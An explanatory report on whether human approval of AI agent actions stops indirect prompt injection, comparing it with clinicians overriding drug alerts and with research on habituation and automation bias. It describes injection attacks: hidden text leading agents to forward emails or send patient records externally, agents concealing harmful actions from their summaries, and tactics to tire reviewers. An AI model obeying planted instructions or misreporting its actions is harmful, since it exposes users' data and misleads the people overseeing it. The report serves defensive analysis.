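# Human approval of AI agent actions as a defence against prompt injection: when reviewers pass injected instructions on, and what restores scrutiny

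## How can an injected instruction pass through the person who is meant to stop it?

Some AI systems that act on someone's behalf need a person's approval before doing anything consequential, such as sending a file or spending money. This helps guard against prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material the system will read. The safeguard depends on the person checking each action, because approving one without checking can give a planted instruction authority it didn't have.

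Agents are AI systems that carry out a task in several steps by using tools such as email, files or a patient record. Each agent is built around a language model, which takes in text and produces text. Some of the text it produces is a tool call, which is a request for the surrounding software to perform one action, such as searching an inbox, opening a file or sending a message. The software runs the call and returns the result to the model as more text, and the model then writes its next step. After a dozen rounds, the agent has read a lot of text that its user did not write and may never look at.

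Indirect prompt injection is an attack in which instructions placed in outside content that an agent reads change what the agent does. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the concept and showed that the attack worked against Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant, which followed instructions on a web page that were hidden from the visitor. In an example from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Fable 5.1, an attacker sends an email with hidden text telling the agent to forward a month of internal messages. When the user asks for a summary of the inbox, the agent reads the hidden text along with everything else and, if the attack works, forwards the messages as though the user had asked it to. The attacker does not need to know who the user is, since the same email can go to a thousand inboxes.

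Suppose a hospital uses an agent to read referral letters, open each patient's record and prepare an appointment. One letter contains an instruction, in white text on a white background, to send the patient's records to an address outside the hospital. The agent treats the instruction as part of its job and asks a clinician for permission to send the records. Sending them would be an injected action, meaning one that the agent proposes because of planted text rather than because its user wanted it.

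### Why a model cannot dependably separate instructions from data

Conventional software can keep commands separate from data, but a language model receives the developer's rules, the user's request and the referral letter all as text. Only its training inclines it to act on some parts and merely read others. Greshake and colleagues compared processing untrusted retrieved text to running arbitrary code.

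Developers have tried to restore the separation between instructions and data. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) surveys defences that include schemes that mark or encode untrusted text so that the model can recognise it, training that teaches the model to respect those markers, and separate classifiers that scan incoming content for injected instructions. All three assume that a defence should look for instructions inside data.

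Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, dispute that assumption. Their example is an email that requests a travel refund and adds that the department head has approved it. Nothing in the email looks like an attack. Whether it is one depends on whether the department head did approve the refund, and an agent that ignores all such statements will also ignore the true ones. To test this, they built 4,200 pairs of emails that differed in a single clause. One version claimed an authorisation that the user had not given, and the other made a neutral request. Two widely available injection classifiers scored close to chance at telling the versions apart (0.43 and 0.59, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). The classifiers saw the emails without the user's own request, which made the test harder, but software that screens incoming mail in isolation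 also lacks that context.

They draw an informal impossibility argument from this. Some actions are appropriate only if a certain fact is true, for instance that a manager has agreed. An attacker can always assert that fact. An agent that can't verify it must either accept the assertion and let some attacks through, or reject it and block some legitimate work. No fixed rule avoids both errors. The argument holds only if the agent has no way to check, and a human reviewer can provide one because the user knows what they asked for.

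### How often injection succeeds now

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a large public competition in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models from the leading developers. They succeeded 8,648 times, or roughly 3% of the time. Every model was vulnerable, with attack success rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants could read the conversation before writing their attack and knew the exact tool call they had to trigger, which are advantages a real attacker would rarely have. The researchers therefore treat the rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks of this kind.

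Newer models do better. Gray Swan, the security company that ran the competition, turned the strongest entries into a benchmark that measures the chance that at least one of several attempts succeeds. For Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic reports 0.1% after one attempt and 1.0% after fifteen, while most models from other developers in its comparison fell between 24% and 53% after fifteen. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports 8.5% after fifteen attempts on a nearly identical set of attacks, down from 27.0% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

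These figures depend heavily on who is attacking. Gray Swan also trained an automated attacker on 40 coding scenarios and gave it 200 attempts at each. It succeeded against Fable 5.1 at least once in 38 scenarios and in 57% of all attempts. All of those successes came through Claude Opus 4.8, an older model to which Anthropic's software diverts some security-related requests. No attack succeeded on the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself, but users' requests are diverted in the same way, so users are exposed to the same weakness. An additional filter on incoming content cut the share of successful attempts to 13%, though the attacker still succeeded at least once in 36 scenarios. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian found a similar gap between fixed and adaptive attacks. An email assistant resisted more than 99% of a fixed set of attacks, but 96.7% of attacks succeeded once an automated process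 tailored the false context to the assistant.

Attack success rates vary more widely in tests built on other tasks. Nguyen and colleagues ran 19 models, many of them small or now old, through long command-line tasks. Attacks succeeded in 19.6% of runs on average, ranging from 3.2% to 41.9% by model, and no model openly refused in more than 1% of runs. In *I-HITL* (2026), an attack that removed a spending cap and another that stole credentials each worked at least once against seven of ten models, though never against a Claude model. The most encouraging results come from web browsing, where The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks in 129 scenarios against Claude Opus 5 running in Anthropic's own software. The article also cites OpenAI's earlier admission that the problem may never be fully solved.

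Injection has become uncommon for well-defended agents, but it is not negligible. An organisation whose agents read thousands of outside documents a day should expect its reviewers to be asked to approve some injected actions, a few among many legitimate ones.

### What approval adds, and what it gives away

An approval prompt is a request that a person allow or deny an agent's action before it runs. The person who answers it, the reviewer, is often the agent's own user. OpenAI describes one common arrangement, in which a written policy specifies when the model must pause for the user's consent, for example before certain messages or purchases. In simulated office work full of ambiguous instructions, the policy cut the rate of harmful outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and from 3.4% to 3.0% for the more careful GPT-6 Astra. These rates measure how the agents behaved under the policy,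 not how well a person would judge the requests.

Human approval is meant to help because the reviewer's judgement is independent of the model's. Hidden text that misleads a language model has no effect on a clinician who never sees it, and the clinician knows things that the letter's author cannot alter, such as which practices the hospital deals with. Suppose an attack makes the agent propose a harmful action with probability *p*, and the reviewer blocks a share *c* of such proposals. The harmful action then goes ahead with probability *p* × (1 − *c*). If injection works one time in ten and the reviewer stops nine proposals in ten, one attack in a hundred gets through. This calculation holds only if every harmful action triggers an approval request and the attacker cannot influence *c*. If the model decides when to ask for approval, text that misleads it may also lead it to skip the request.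 If the request draws on the agent's own description of the action, the attacker can influence what the reviewer reads.

Approval also gives the injected request the reviewer's authority. Whoever wrote a referral letter has no right to order the disclosure of a patient's records. Once the clinician clicks "approve", however, the hospital's mail system receives an instruction from the hospital's own agent with a clinician's permission attached, and the log records the clinician's name. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian describe many injections as false claims that would make the action proper if they were true, and a claim of authorisation is a typical one. A careless approval makes that claim true, so any later check for the user's consent will find it. If the software forbids the agent to send records outside the hospital without approval, the injected action is possible only because the clinician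 approved it.

### Three routes through the reviewer

Most directly, the reviewer can approve the injected action. The reviewer need not be very negligent to do so, because an injected action can look like part of the job. Dziemian and colleagues designed the harmful actions in their competition to be close to the agent's current task. For instance, an agent sorting email would mark a message about a contract deadline as read. Sending records is also an ordinary step in a referral, and the clinician would have to notice that this address does not belong to the referring practice. The approval prompt shows the clinician the action but may not show where the idea for it came from.

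A reviewer can also go wrong by acting on a false report from the agent. The agent may already have taken the harmful step, or the person may take it by hand on the agent's advice. To win in the competition, an attack generally had to trigger the harmful action and leave no sign of it in the final answer to the user. In the contract example, the agent marked the message as read, left it out of its summary and presented the rest of the inbox as usual. Among attempts that triggered the harmful action, about 53% also left no sign of it in the final answer with Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared with about 24% with Claude Opus 4.5. Most agents log their tool calls, which would expose the discrepancy, but Dziemian and colleagues consider these logs too long and complex for people to inspect effectively. In the hospital, the clinician might read that the agent had "sent the usual documents to the referring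 doctor" and sign off the referral.

Greshake and colleagues anticipated this in 2023. They described the model as a layer between people and information that attackers can manipulate and people may still over-rely on. In their tests, a manipulated model could search for evidence to support the planted claim, which makes a false report harder to spot than a bare assertion. They expected the risk to grow when the user can't easily verify the underlying material, such as a long document or one in a foreign language.

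In the remaining route, the reviewer copies injected content into a place that other people and software trust, and no suspicious tool call is needed. Suppose the hidden line in the referral letter had stated a false allergy. The agent includes the allergy in its draft summary, the clinician accepts the draft, and the patient record now contains it under the clinician's name. The record doesn't show that the text came from an outside author, so the next doctor or agent to open it has no reason to distrust it. If the copied passage contains an instruction and not just a false fact, a later agent may follow it. Greshake and colleagues described an automated version, in which an injection copies itself into an agent's long-term memory and takes effect again in later sessions.

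*When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) tested how often text planted in source documents corrupts the compliance documents that models produce from them. Its six tasks included customs classification, chemical hazard classification and quality inspection. The planted text achieved its aim in 1,953 of 3,000 trials, or 65.1%. Attacks that falsified the content did best, succeeding in 74% of procurement trials and 97% of predictive maintenance trials. The experiment stopped at the model's output, so it shows how often a corrupted draft would reach a reviewer. A reviewer who compared the draft with the source might still have caught many of them, but the agent was supposed to save the reviewer that work.

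### Overriding an alert and approving an action

Hospitals have long had busy clinicians respond to software warnings, called clinical alerts. These usually appear while a clinician is placing an order, for example because two drugs interact. Clinicians override most of the alerts they see, meaning they continue despite the warning. They are often right to do so, since the software may have less information about the patient than they do.

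A clinician who overrides a drug alert has already chosen a treatment, has reasons for it, and is dismissing an objection. The clinician in the referral case never decided to send records anywhere. The agent proposed it, and the approval prompt raises no objection. A drug alert also names the drug and the hazard, while an approval prompt may leave the reviewer to discover that there is a hazard. Finally, the author of an injected action has a strong incentive to make it look routine, whereas no one designs a drug interaction to deceive a doctor. Evidence about alerts is therefore useful for understanding reviewers' attention and habits, but much less useful for understanding how they are deceived.

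In both situations, the quickest response is to carry on. One click dismisses the alert and completes the order, and one click on "approve" completes the referral. Heeding the alert means reworking the prescription. Denying the agent's request means opening the letter, finding out whose address it is and perhaps telephoning the referring practice while the next patient waits.

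## What do clinicians do with a constant stream of automated alerts?

Clinicians override most alerts, usually rightly, but they also override some valid ones. Researchers have counted and graded these decisions for more than twenty years, so there is a long record to compare with the much newer practice of approving an agent's actions.

### From order to override

When a doctor signs a drug order on a hospital computer, the software compares it with the patient's record, including known allergies, current drugs, age and kidney function, and displays an alert if one of its rules applies. The rules tend to be simple. At the Alabama hospital studied in *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (Masud, Cimino and Colicchio, 2026), an allergy alert can fire because the patient's allergy list contains the drug being ordered, a different drug of the same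 class (such as morphine when the order is for codeine), or a more distant chemical relative. Only 9.7% of the hospital's allergy alerts in 2023 involved a listed allergy to the ordered drug itself.

*Rising drug allergy alert overrides in electronic health records* (Topaz, Seger and colleagues) describes the alert window that doctors saw at two Boston hospitals. The window showed the recorded allergen, the drug on order, how closely the two matched and, if known, the patient's earlier reaction. The doctor then had to cancel the drug or override the alert. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* (Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues, 2022) examined two Riyadh hospitals, where users overriding an alert chose a reason from a menu and then saw a box for a typed explanation.

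All the Riyadh alerts were "soft stops", which a doctor can always click past. Firmer alerts had a much larger effect at one hospital, where mandatory alerts intercepted 96.9% of the prescriptions they flagged and reminder-level alerts intercepted 1% (*Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions*, 2026).

Over two and a half years, the Riyadh system produced 2.8 million alerts for about 863,000 inpatient drug orders, or more than three per order. Almost 80% of all its alerts concerned duplicate drugs. A doctor who ordered a nine-milligram dose of the blood thinner warfarin as tablets of different strengths could trigger several of these at once.

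### How often clinicians override, and the reasons they give

*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies, in which clinicians overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of alerts. Each study's researchers, usually pharmacists or physicians working from patients' charts, judged whether the overrides were appropriate. The share they judged appropriate ranged from 29.4% to 100%, and from 0% to 95% for drug interaction alerts. An average of these figures would mean little, because hospitals switch on different alerts and researchers used different criteria for appropriateness in each study.

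Override rates have not fallen over time. Topaz and colleagues analysed 611,192 drug allergy alerts and found that the share overridden rose from 83.3% in 2004 to 87.6% in 2013. Doctors in Riyadh overrode 95.2% of 4.4 million alerts of all kinds between 2015 and 2017. At the Alabama hospital, the override rate for allergy alerts was 98.9% in 2023. Labelling an alert as serious does not necessarily stop prescribers from overriding it. In *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* (2022), prescribers at a teaching hospital overrode 88.2% of the 38,409 alerts that its software classed as "very severe".

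In the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, clinicians' most common reasons for overriding alerts were that they would monitor the patient and that the patient had tolerated the drug before. Either can be sound. At one of the Boston hospitals, about half of the recorded reasons were that the patient had tolerated the drug, but another 31% were vague or meaningless entries, some of them a single letter. In Riyadh, doctors selected no reason for 37.7% of overrides, and 68% of the 13,461 explanations they typed were nonsense such as "Gjgfh". Physicians in Alabama told Masud and colleagues that they often anticipate a false alarm and pick a meaningless reason, such as the default option.

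A clinician who gives a sensible reason for overriding an alert may not have followed through on it. Poly and colleagues point out that nobody had confirmed that the doctors who promised to monitor a patient did so.

### Why an override rate is not an error rate

An alert can be correct but irrelevant to the patient. In *Clinical–pharmaceutical assessment of medication CDSS alerts* (Bauer, Busse and colleagues, 2025), pairs of pharmacists checked 647 alerts at Erlangen University Hospital in Germany, nearly all of which the software had graded severe. They found 535 correct in content but only 105 (16% of the total) relevant. For example, one alert correctly warned that taking candesartan with spironolactone can raise potassium to dangerous levels, but the pharmacists rated it irrelevant if the patient's potassium was normal. The hospital had tried to avoid irrelevant alerts by turning off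 12 of the system's 19 types of check before introducing it. *Drug interaction alerts in older primary care patients* (2022) similarly found that only one alert in eleven justified action before the patient's next regular visit.

If most alerts are irrelevant, a clinician should override most of them. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* (2026) therefore warns against equating overrides with fatigue, inattention or unsafe care. In Riyadh, two pharmacists graded 307 overridden alerts. They judged that 80% of the alerts had fired as designed, and that 79% of the overrides were nevertheless right for the patient. Inappropriate overrides were most common among allergy alerts. Only 16 of the 37 overrides of alerts for newly recorded allergies were appropriate.

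Doctors can respond appropriately to most alerts and still miss over half of the relevant ones. In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support* (Park, Chae and colleagues, 2022), a physician, a pharmacist and a nurse reviewed 382 alerts from a Seoul emergency department. The alerts appeared beside the order and did not require a response. The panel judged the doctors' responses appropriate in 92.4% of cases, but only 28 of the alerts were relevant to the patient, and the doctors wrongly overrode 15 of those.

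Those figures are rough. The study sampled from the 20 medication alerts that doctors overrode often, which probably makes the system look worse than it was, and the reviewers' initial agreement on whether a response was appropriate was only fair. The study also showed that computer logs can overstate how often doctors heed alerts. The log recorded 182 alerts as heeded, but the patients' records showed that in about 155 of those cases a doctor had ordered the same drug again within 48 hours.

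Suppose a clinician sees 1,000 alerts, of which 70 are valid, roughly the proportion in Seoul. Four ways of responding would have the following results.

| Way of responding | Valid alerts heeded (of 70) | Irrelevant alerts overridden (of 930) | Override rate | Correct responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges every alert correctly | 70 | 930 | 93.0% | 100% |
| Misses half of the valid alerts | 35 | 930 | 96.5% | 96.5% |
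| Overrides everything unread | 0 | 930 | 100% | 93.0% |
| Heeds 70 alerts at random | about 5 | about 865 | 93.0% | 87.0% |

The clinician who judges every alert correctly and the one who overrides alerts at random have the same override rate, and the one who overrides every alert without reading it is right 93% of the time. Telling them apart requires checking which alerts were valid and counting how many of those each clinician followed.

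Clinicians in Boston overrode 74.6% of alerts in which the drug exactly matched the recorded allergen, compared with 89.1% when the two only belonged to the same group. Among the exact matches, however, the severity of the earlier reaction made almost no difference. Clinicians overrode 74.1% of the alerts that warned of a potentially life-threatening reaction and 75.1% of those that did not.

In Alabama, doctors overrode 98.9% of allergy alerts when the patient had an earlier dose of the drug on record and 98.8% when there was none. About 70% of the alerts were in the first group, where the earlier dose is often a good reason to override. Many of the other overrides may also have been correct, since a patient can have tolerated a drug elsewhere and most of the alerts involved a drug other than the recorded allergen. But one would also expect such similar rates if doctors had stopped reading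 the alerts, and Masud and colleagues raise automatic overriding as an alternative explanation for their results.

Clinicians can be much more selective when an alert contains new information. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (2025) covers alerts for patients whose genes affect how they break down certain common painkillers. Clinicians accepted 1,479 of 2,361 alerts (63%). They accepted 40% when the patient had taken such a painkiller before and 96% when they had not.

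### Workload, number of alerts and repetition

Alert fatigue is a decline in clinicians' response to alerts after they have received many, most of little use. Tiredness, a crowded screen or repetition of the same message could each cause it. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, tried to separate these causes. They used three and a half years of records from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York City, covering about 1.27 million reminders, such as notices that a vaccine was due, and 326,000 drug alerts.

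Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a given reminder for each additional reminder they received per visit. Acceptance also fell by 10% for every five-percentage-point increase in the share of a clinician's reminders that were repeats for the same patient in the same year. These are relative changes, so a 20% acceptance rate would fall to 14% with one more reminder per visit. Total workload, measured by patients and visits per year, had no detectable effect on acceptance.

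Clinicians also tended to accept drug alerts less often when the alerts were repeated. But they accepted so few, under 1%, that the rate had little room to fall, and the decline was not statistically significant after adjustment.

This study was observational, and it measured workload by yearly visits, which can't show whether a clinician was running late when an alert appeared. Interviews suggest that the clinician's situation at that moment matters. In *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* (Khan and Schnipper, 2026), a clinician at a Boston hospital described clicking through alerts when trying to enter orders quickly. Hospital staff interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026) described dismissing alerts that appeared as they opened a patient's chart, because they had opened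 it to do something else.

The effect of repetition is also hard to interpret. Topaz and colleagues found that doctors overrode 77.4% of first-time allergy alerts and 89.7% of repeated ones. Some of this difference is sensible, because a doctor who has already established that a patient tolerates codeine doesn't need to do so again the next day. Ancker and colleagues found that clinicians who had overridden a drug alert once overrode its repeats for the same patient 99.9% of the time, compared with 58.4% if they had accepted it the first time. That could reflect settled medical judgement or habit, and the records don't show which.

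Ancker and colleagues found no clear sign that clinicians responded less the longer an alert had been in use. They followed six new reminders, and response peaked early and then declined for only one. That reminder was for flu vaccination, and response probably fell because patients seen later in the season had already been vaccinated elsewhere. Six reminders is a small sample, however, and an earlier experiment they cite did find a decline. Doctors' response to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

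Other evidence on the number of alerts is also mixed. Ancker and colleagues cite an influential review that found no relationship across studies between the volume of alerts and the percentage overridden. But they also describe a small study of warfarin interactions in which expert reviewers identified inappropriate overrides. The only factor associated with these was the number of noncritical alerts that arrived at the same time. The warfarin study is more relevant here because it concerns inappropriate overrides rather than all overrides.

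Doctors' accounts fit the idea that useful alerts get overlooked when there are too many others. Takizawa, Nakayama and colleagues (2025), in *Physicians' Perspectives on Prescription Alerts*, surveyed physicians and dentists at a Japanese university hospital. Of the 150 respondents who prescribed drugs, 81% considered the alerts excessive and 55% said they sometimes dismissed one without examining it. Yet 39% said an alert had at some point prevented a serious prescribing error. Only a quarter of the staff responded, and those with strong feelings about alerts may have been more likely to do so.

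### When a wrong override harms a patient

Five studies in the review by Poly and colleagues compared harm after appropriate and inappropriate overrides, and all five found more harm after inappropriate ones. One study of intensive care patients found 16.5 harmful drug events per 100 inappropriate overrides and 2.74 per 100 appropriate ones. *Evaluation of Harm Associated with High Dose‑Range Clinical Decision Support Overrides* (Wong, Rehr and colleagues, 2018) followed alerts about excessive doses in intensive care, and Poly and colleagues give its corresponding rates as 5.0 and 1.3. These studies were observational, and the first counted possible as well as definite harms, so the link between inappropriate overrides and harm is more certain than its size.

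In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, Slight, Seger and colleagues (2013) examined eight overrides by each of the 62 primary care clinicians who overrode drug interaction alerts most often. Of the 496 overrides, 158 were inappropriate. The most common dangers were a sharp fall in blood pressure, toxic levels of serotonin, and heart damage. The hospitals had already filtered out many unimportant alerts.

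Injuries from overridden alerts appear to be uncommon. AHRQ PSNet's *Evaluation of medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides* (2017) summarises a review that identified seven harmful drug events among more than 47,000 overridden alerts in intensive care. *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking* (Légat, Van Laere and colleagues, 2018) found only one study that measured outcomes specifically for allergy alerts, and it also reported infrequent harm. Takizawa and colleagues searched a national Japanese database of medical incidents from 2019 to 2021 and found 13 reports in which someone had bypassed or overridden an alert.

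The numbers are low partly because an override is rarely the last check. Pharmacists at the teaching hospital with the "very severe" alerts reviewed overrides afterwards and recommended a change in 3.2% of cases. Prescribers accepted 79.2% of those recommendations. In Erlangen, pharmacists who joined the weekly ward rounds had time and the whole chart, and they made 244 interventions, 158 of them without a prompt from an alert.

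### What carries over to approving an agent's actions

Like a high override rate among clinicians, a high approval rate among reviewers doesn't prove carelessness, because most of the actions an agent proposes are legitimate. The figure that matters for security is the catch rate, the share of harmful proposed actions that a reviewer blocks. The closest clinical equivalent is the share of relevant alerts that doctors in Seoul heeded, 13 of 28, but that sample is too small and particular to provide an estimate for any other group.

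Harmful actions also probably make up a much smaller share of what a reviewer sees. If one proposed action in 2,000 is injected, a reviewer who approves everything without looking is right 99.95% of the time but stops no attacks.

The findings on number and repetition probably also apply to agent approval requests, at least in direction. An agent that asks for permission ten times during one task, mostly for near-identical steps, puts its reviewer in much the same position as the New York clinicians who stopped accepting reminders. The size of the effect may differ, since accepting a vaccine reminder and blocking a suspicious file transfer are very different decisions. The hospital experience also suggests that the number of requests will tend to grow. Members of the committees that oversee alerts told Khan and Schnipper that their colleagues feared a missed warning more than an unnecessary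 one. A member of the information systems staff considered an alert very good if clinicians accepted it even 20% of the time. Whoever sets the approval rules for an agent has a similar incentive to add prompts, because they may lose their job over a missing prompt but face no penalty for an extra one.

The clinicians' advantages do not carry over so easily to people supervising agents. Clinicians have years of training in exactly the decision the alert concerns, and they can examine the patient. A person supervising an agent may have read less of the relevant material than the agent. The clinician in the referral example is an expert on the patient's illness but has no special knowledge of which email addresses belong to the referring practice. There may also be nobody to check the decision afterwards, as a pharmacist would. Mistakes can be harder to limit too, because a doctor can stop a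 drug at the first sign of a rash but nobody can recall records already emailed to a stranger.

An attentive clinician can also often tell a valid drug alert from a useless one by clues such as an exact match with the recorded allergen or new information about the patient's genes. An attacker can remove such clues from an injected action, and might also plant text that makes the agent request several harmless permissions first, so that the harmful request arrives in the middle of a dull series. The clinical studies measured attention without this interference, so a reviewer as attentive as the doctors in Seoul could catch a smaller share of injected actions than those doctors caught of valid alerts.

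## Why do people stop checking a system that is usually right?

Habituation, automation complacency, automation bias and a tendency to miss rare targets can each lead people to stop checking. These mechanisms have different causes, so a remedy for one may do nothing for another. Writers often treat them as a single problem, called fatigue or over-trust, because any of them can end with the reviewer clicking "approve".

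In the referral case, a habituated clinician sees the approval prompt but no longer takes in its words. A complacent clinician is busy with a patient and doesn't look at what the agent is doing. A clinician with automation bias reads the prompt and assumes the address is right because the agent chose it. A clinician who has approved 1,999 legitimate requests may notice that the address is slightly odd but let it pass, because odd details have always turned out harmless.

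### Habituation

Habituation is a weakening response to a stimulus that keeps recurring without consequence. On one standard account, the brain forms a model of a stimulus when it first appears, compares later stimuli with that model, and responds less when they match. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues (2015) scanned people's brains as they looked at security warnings. Activity in the visual processing centres dropped sharply at the second exposure and kept falling. People also spend less time on a message they have seen before. In one study described in the review *Harnessing the Challenges and Solutions to Improve Security Warnings*, the time fell from about 15 seconds to 2 within three exposures.

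Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018) followed the effect for longer in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*. They first scanned volunteers over a five-day working week, showing them 260 warnings a day. Attention fell within each session and only partly recovered overnight, so it declined over the week.

They then ran a field experiment with app permission requests, which closely resemble an agent's approval prompts. For three weeks, 102 students installed and ranked apps on their own phones, seeing about five permission requests each weekday. Roughly a third of the requests included a permission the students had been told never to allow, such as recording from the microphone at any time. The students had passed a quiz on these permissions and had been warned that they might lose course credit if they reviewed too many dangerous apps. They refused 87% of the forbidden requests at the start and 64%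 at the end. Among students whose requests always looked the same, the figure fell to 55%. Yet in a survey afterwards, the students rated their concern about the forbidden permissions at 6 out of 7 on average, so they still knew which requests were dangerous.

Habits can also carry over from one kind of message to another. Böhme and Köpsell (2010), in *Trained to accept?*, showed variants of a consent dialog to 80,000 users of an online privacy tool. The more the dialog looked like a software licence agreement, the more users accepted it blindly, presumably because they had clicked through so many of those before. People may therefore bring habits they formed elsewhere to a new agent's approval prompts. They can also easily miss changes in a familiar message. In one online experiment that Vance and colleagues summarise, after users had seen a dialog many times in quick succession, only 14%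 immediately recognised that its content had changed.

People heed some warnings more than others. Akhawe and Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*, analysed 25.4 million security warnings in Chrome and Firefox. Users turned back from more than three-quarters of the warnings about malicious or fraudulent websites, but clicked through 70.2% of Chrome's warnings that it could not confirm a website's identity. The most common cause was a certificate from an issuer the browser didn't trust. Users clicked through 81.8% of those warnings, about half of them within 1.7 seconds. Warnings about expired certificates were less than a third as common, and users clicked through 57.4% of them and took longer to do so.

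Akhawe and Felt interpret this pattern as warning fatigue, but users may also have learned that untrusted certificates usually come from a badly configured website rather than an attack. The warnings that users heeded most were almost never false alarms. Both explanations suggest asking people for approval less often and only with good reason. Breaks and changes to a prompt's appearance also help with habituation specifically. Students whose permission requests kept changing in appearance still refused 76% of the forbidden ones after three weeks.

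### Automation complacency

Automation complacency means monitoring an automated system too little because it usually works. According to *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010), it occurs when other tasks compete with the automated task for a person's attention.

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh published the best-known experiment on this subject in 1993. Volunteers steered a simulated aircraft and managed its fuel by hand while software monitored the engine gauges. The software missed some faults, which the volunteers had to catch. They caught about a third of these faults when the software's reliability stayed constant, and 82% when it alternated between high and low. Constant reliability did not cause a similarly low detection rate among other volunteers who had only the gauges to watch.

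Approving an agent's actions combines the conditions under which volunteers performed worst. A well-defended agent is reliable nearly all the time, and people use one so that they can do something else while it works. A clinician who delegates a referral to see the next patient has another task competing for her attention, much as the volunteers did when they were steering the aircraft.

Neville Moray, an engineering psychologist, objected to the term complacency. Someone who rarely checks a reliable machine may be using their attention sensibly, even though they will miss some failures. On this view, people are complacent only if they check less often than the likelihood and seriousness of a failure justify, so a missed failure doesn't prove complacency. The objection is reasonable for an engine gauge, whose past failure rate is a fair guide to its future. It is weaker for prompt injection,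 because an agent may work faultlessly for a year before it receives its first malicious letter.

Complacency depends on competing tasks, so an employer can reduce it by giving reviewers time when approvals are their only job. Habituation would persist, and could get worse if reviewers spent all of that time looking at near-identical prompts.

### Automation bias

Automation bias occurs when people rely on an automated system's output instead of checking for themselves. They may miss a problem because the system raised no alarm, or they may follow wrong advice. A reviewer who approves an injected action makes the second kind of error.

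In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues tested 27 radiologists on 50 mammograms, each with a suggested category on the standard scale for how suspicious an image is. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from an AI system. The first ten were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Inside Precision Medicine reports that inexperienced radiologists chose the right category almost 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and less than 20% of the time when it was wrong. The most experienced, who averaged more than 15 years of practice, chose correctly 82% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 45.5% of the time when it was wrong.

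Competing tasks don't explain this result, because the radiologists' only job was to examine the image in front of them. Their confidence in the AI and in themselves may have mattered more. The inexperienced radiologists rated the AI's accuracy at a median of nine out of ten and their own skill in using the scale at two, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias, and Mammography Assessment*. Many people who supervise agents are in a similar position, since they delegate tasks they can't do well themselves.

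Wrong advice from a language model can have a similar effect. In a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan by Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 44 physicians diagnosed six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. Those physicians scored 73% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for those who saw the unaltered recommendations. The trial was small and used written cases, so its figures may not apply to ordinary practice.

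One remedy is for people to form their own judgement before they see the system's, as a radiologist can by reading the image first. But a reviewer can't judge whether records should go to a certain address until the agent asks to send them there. The closest equivalent is for the user to state at the start what the task should involve, such as which practice may receive the records, and then compare the agent's request with that.

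### Missing rare targets

People are more likely to miss something when it seldom appears, even if they are looking for it and have no machine to rely on. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had volunteers look for tools among other objects in images resembling baggage X-rays. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. They also gave up searching sooner when tools were rare.

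Some of these misses may have been slips. In a 2007 study, Fleck and Mitroff let volunteers correct their previous answer, and most of the effect disappeared, which suggests that people had got used to pressing "no" and sometimes pressed it before they could stop. But in later experiments by Wolfe's group with more realistic baggage images, people still missed many targets when they could correct themselves.

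Wolfe's group explained the effect as people demanding more evidence before they report a target, rather than losing the ability to see it. To see how large this change can be, suppose a reviewer gives each action a suspicion score. Legitimate actions score 0 on average and harmful ones score 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. If half of all actions are harmful, the reviewer makes the fewest mistakes by denying everything that scores above 1, which misses 16% of the harmful actions. If one action in 2,000 is harmful, the threshold that minimises mistakes rises to 4.8, and the reviewer misses 99.7% of the harmful actions despite being just as able to tell the two kinds apart.

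The reviewer in this model treats approving a harmful action and denying a legitimate one as equally bad. If the first mistake is 1,000 times worse, the best threshold is about 1.35, and the reviewer then misses about 26% of harmful actions and denies about 9% of legitimate ones. Reviewers therefore need to tolerate many false denials, which few employers or users will appreciate.

The same effect appears with email. In *Hacking the Human* (2018), Sawyer and Hancock had volunteers process 300 messages in a simulated clerical job, with attacks making up 1%, 5% or 20% of them. The attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at the 1% rate. Injected actions may well make up less than 1% of the actions a reviewer sees.

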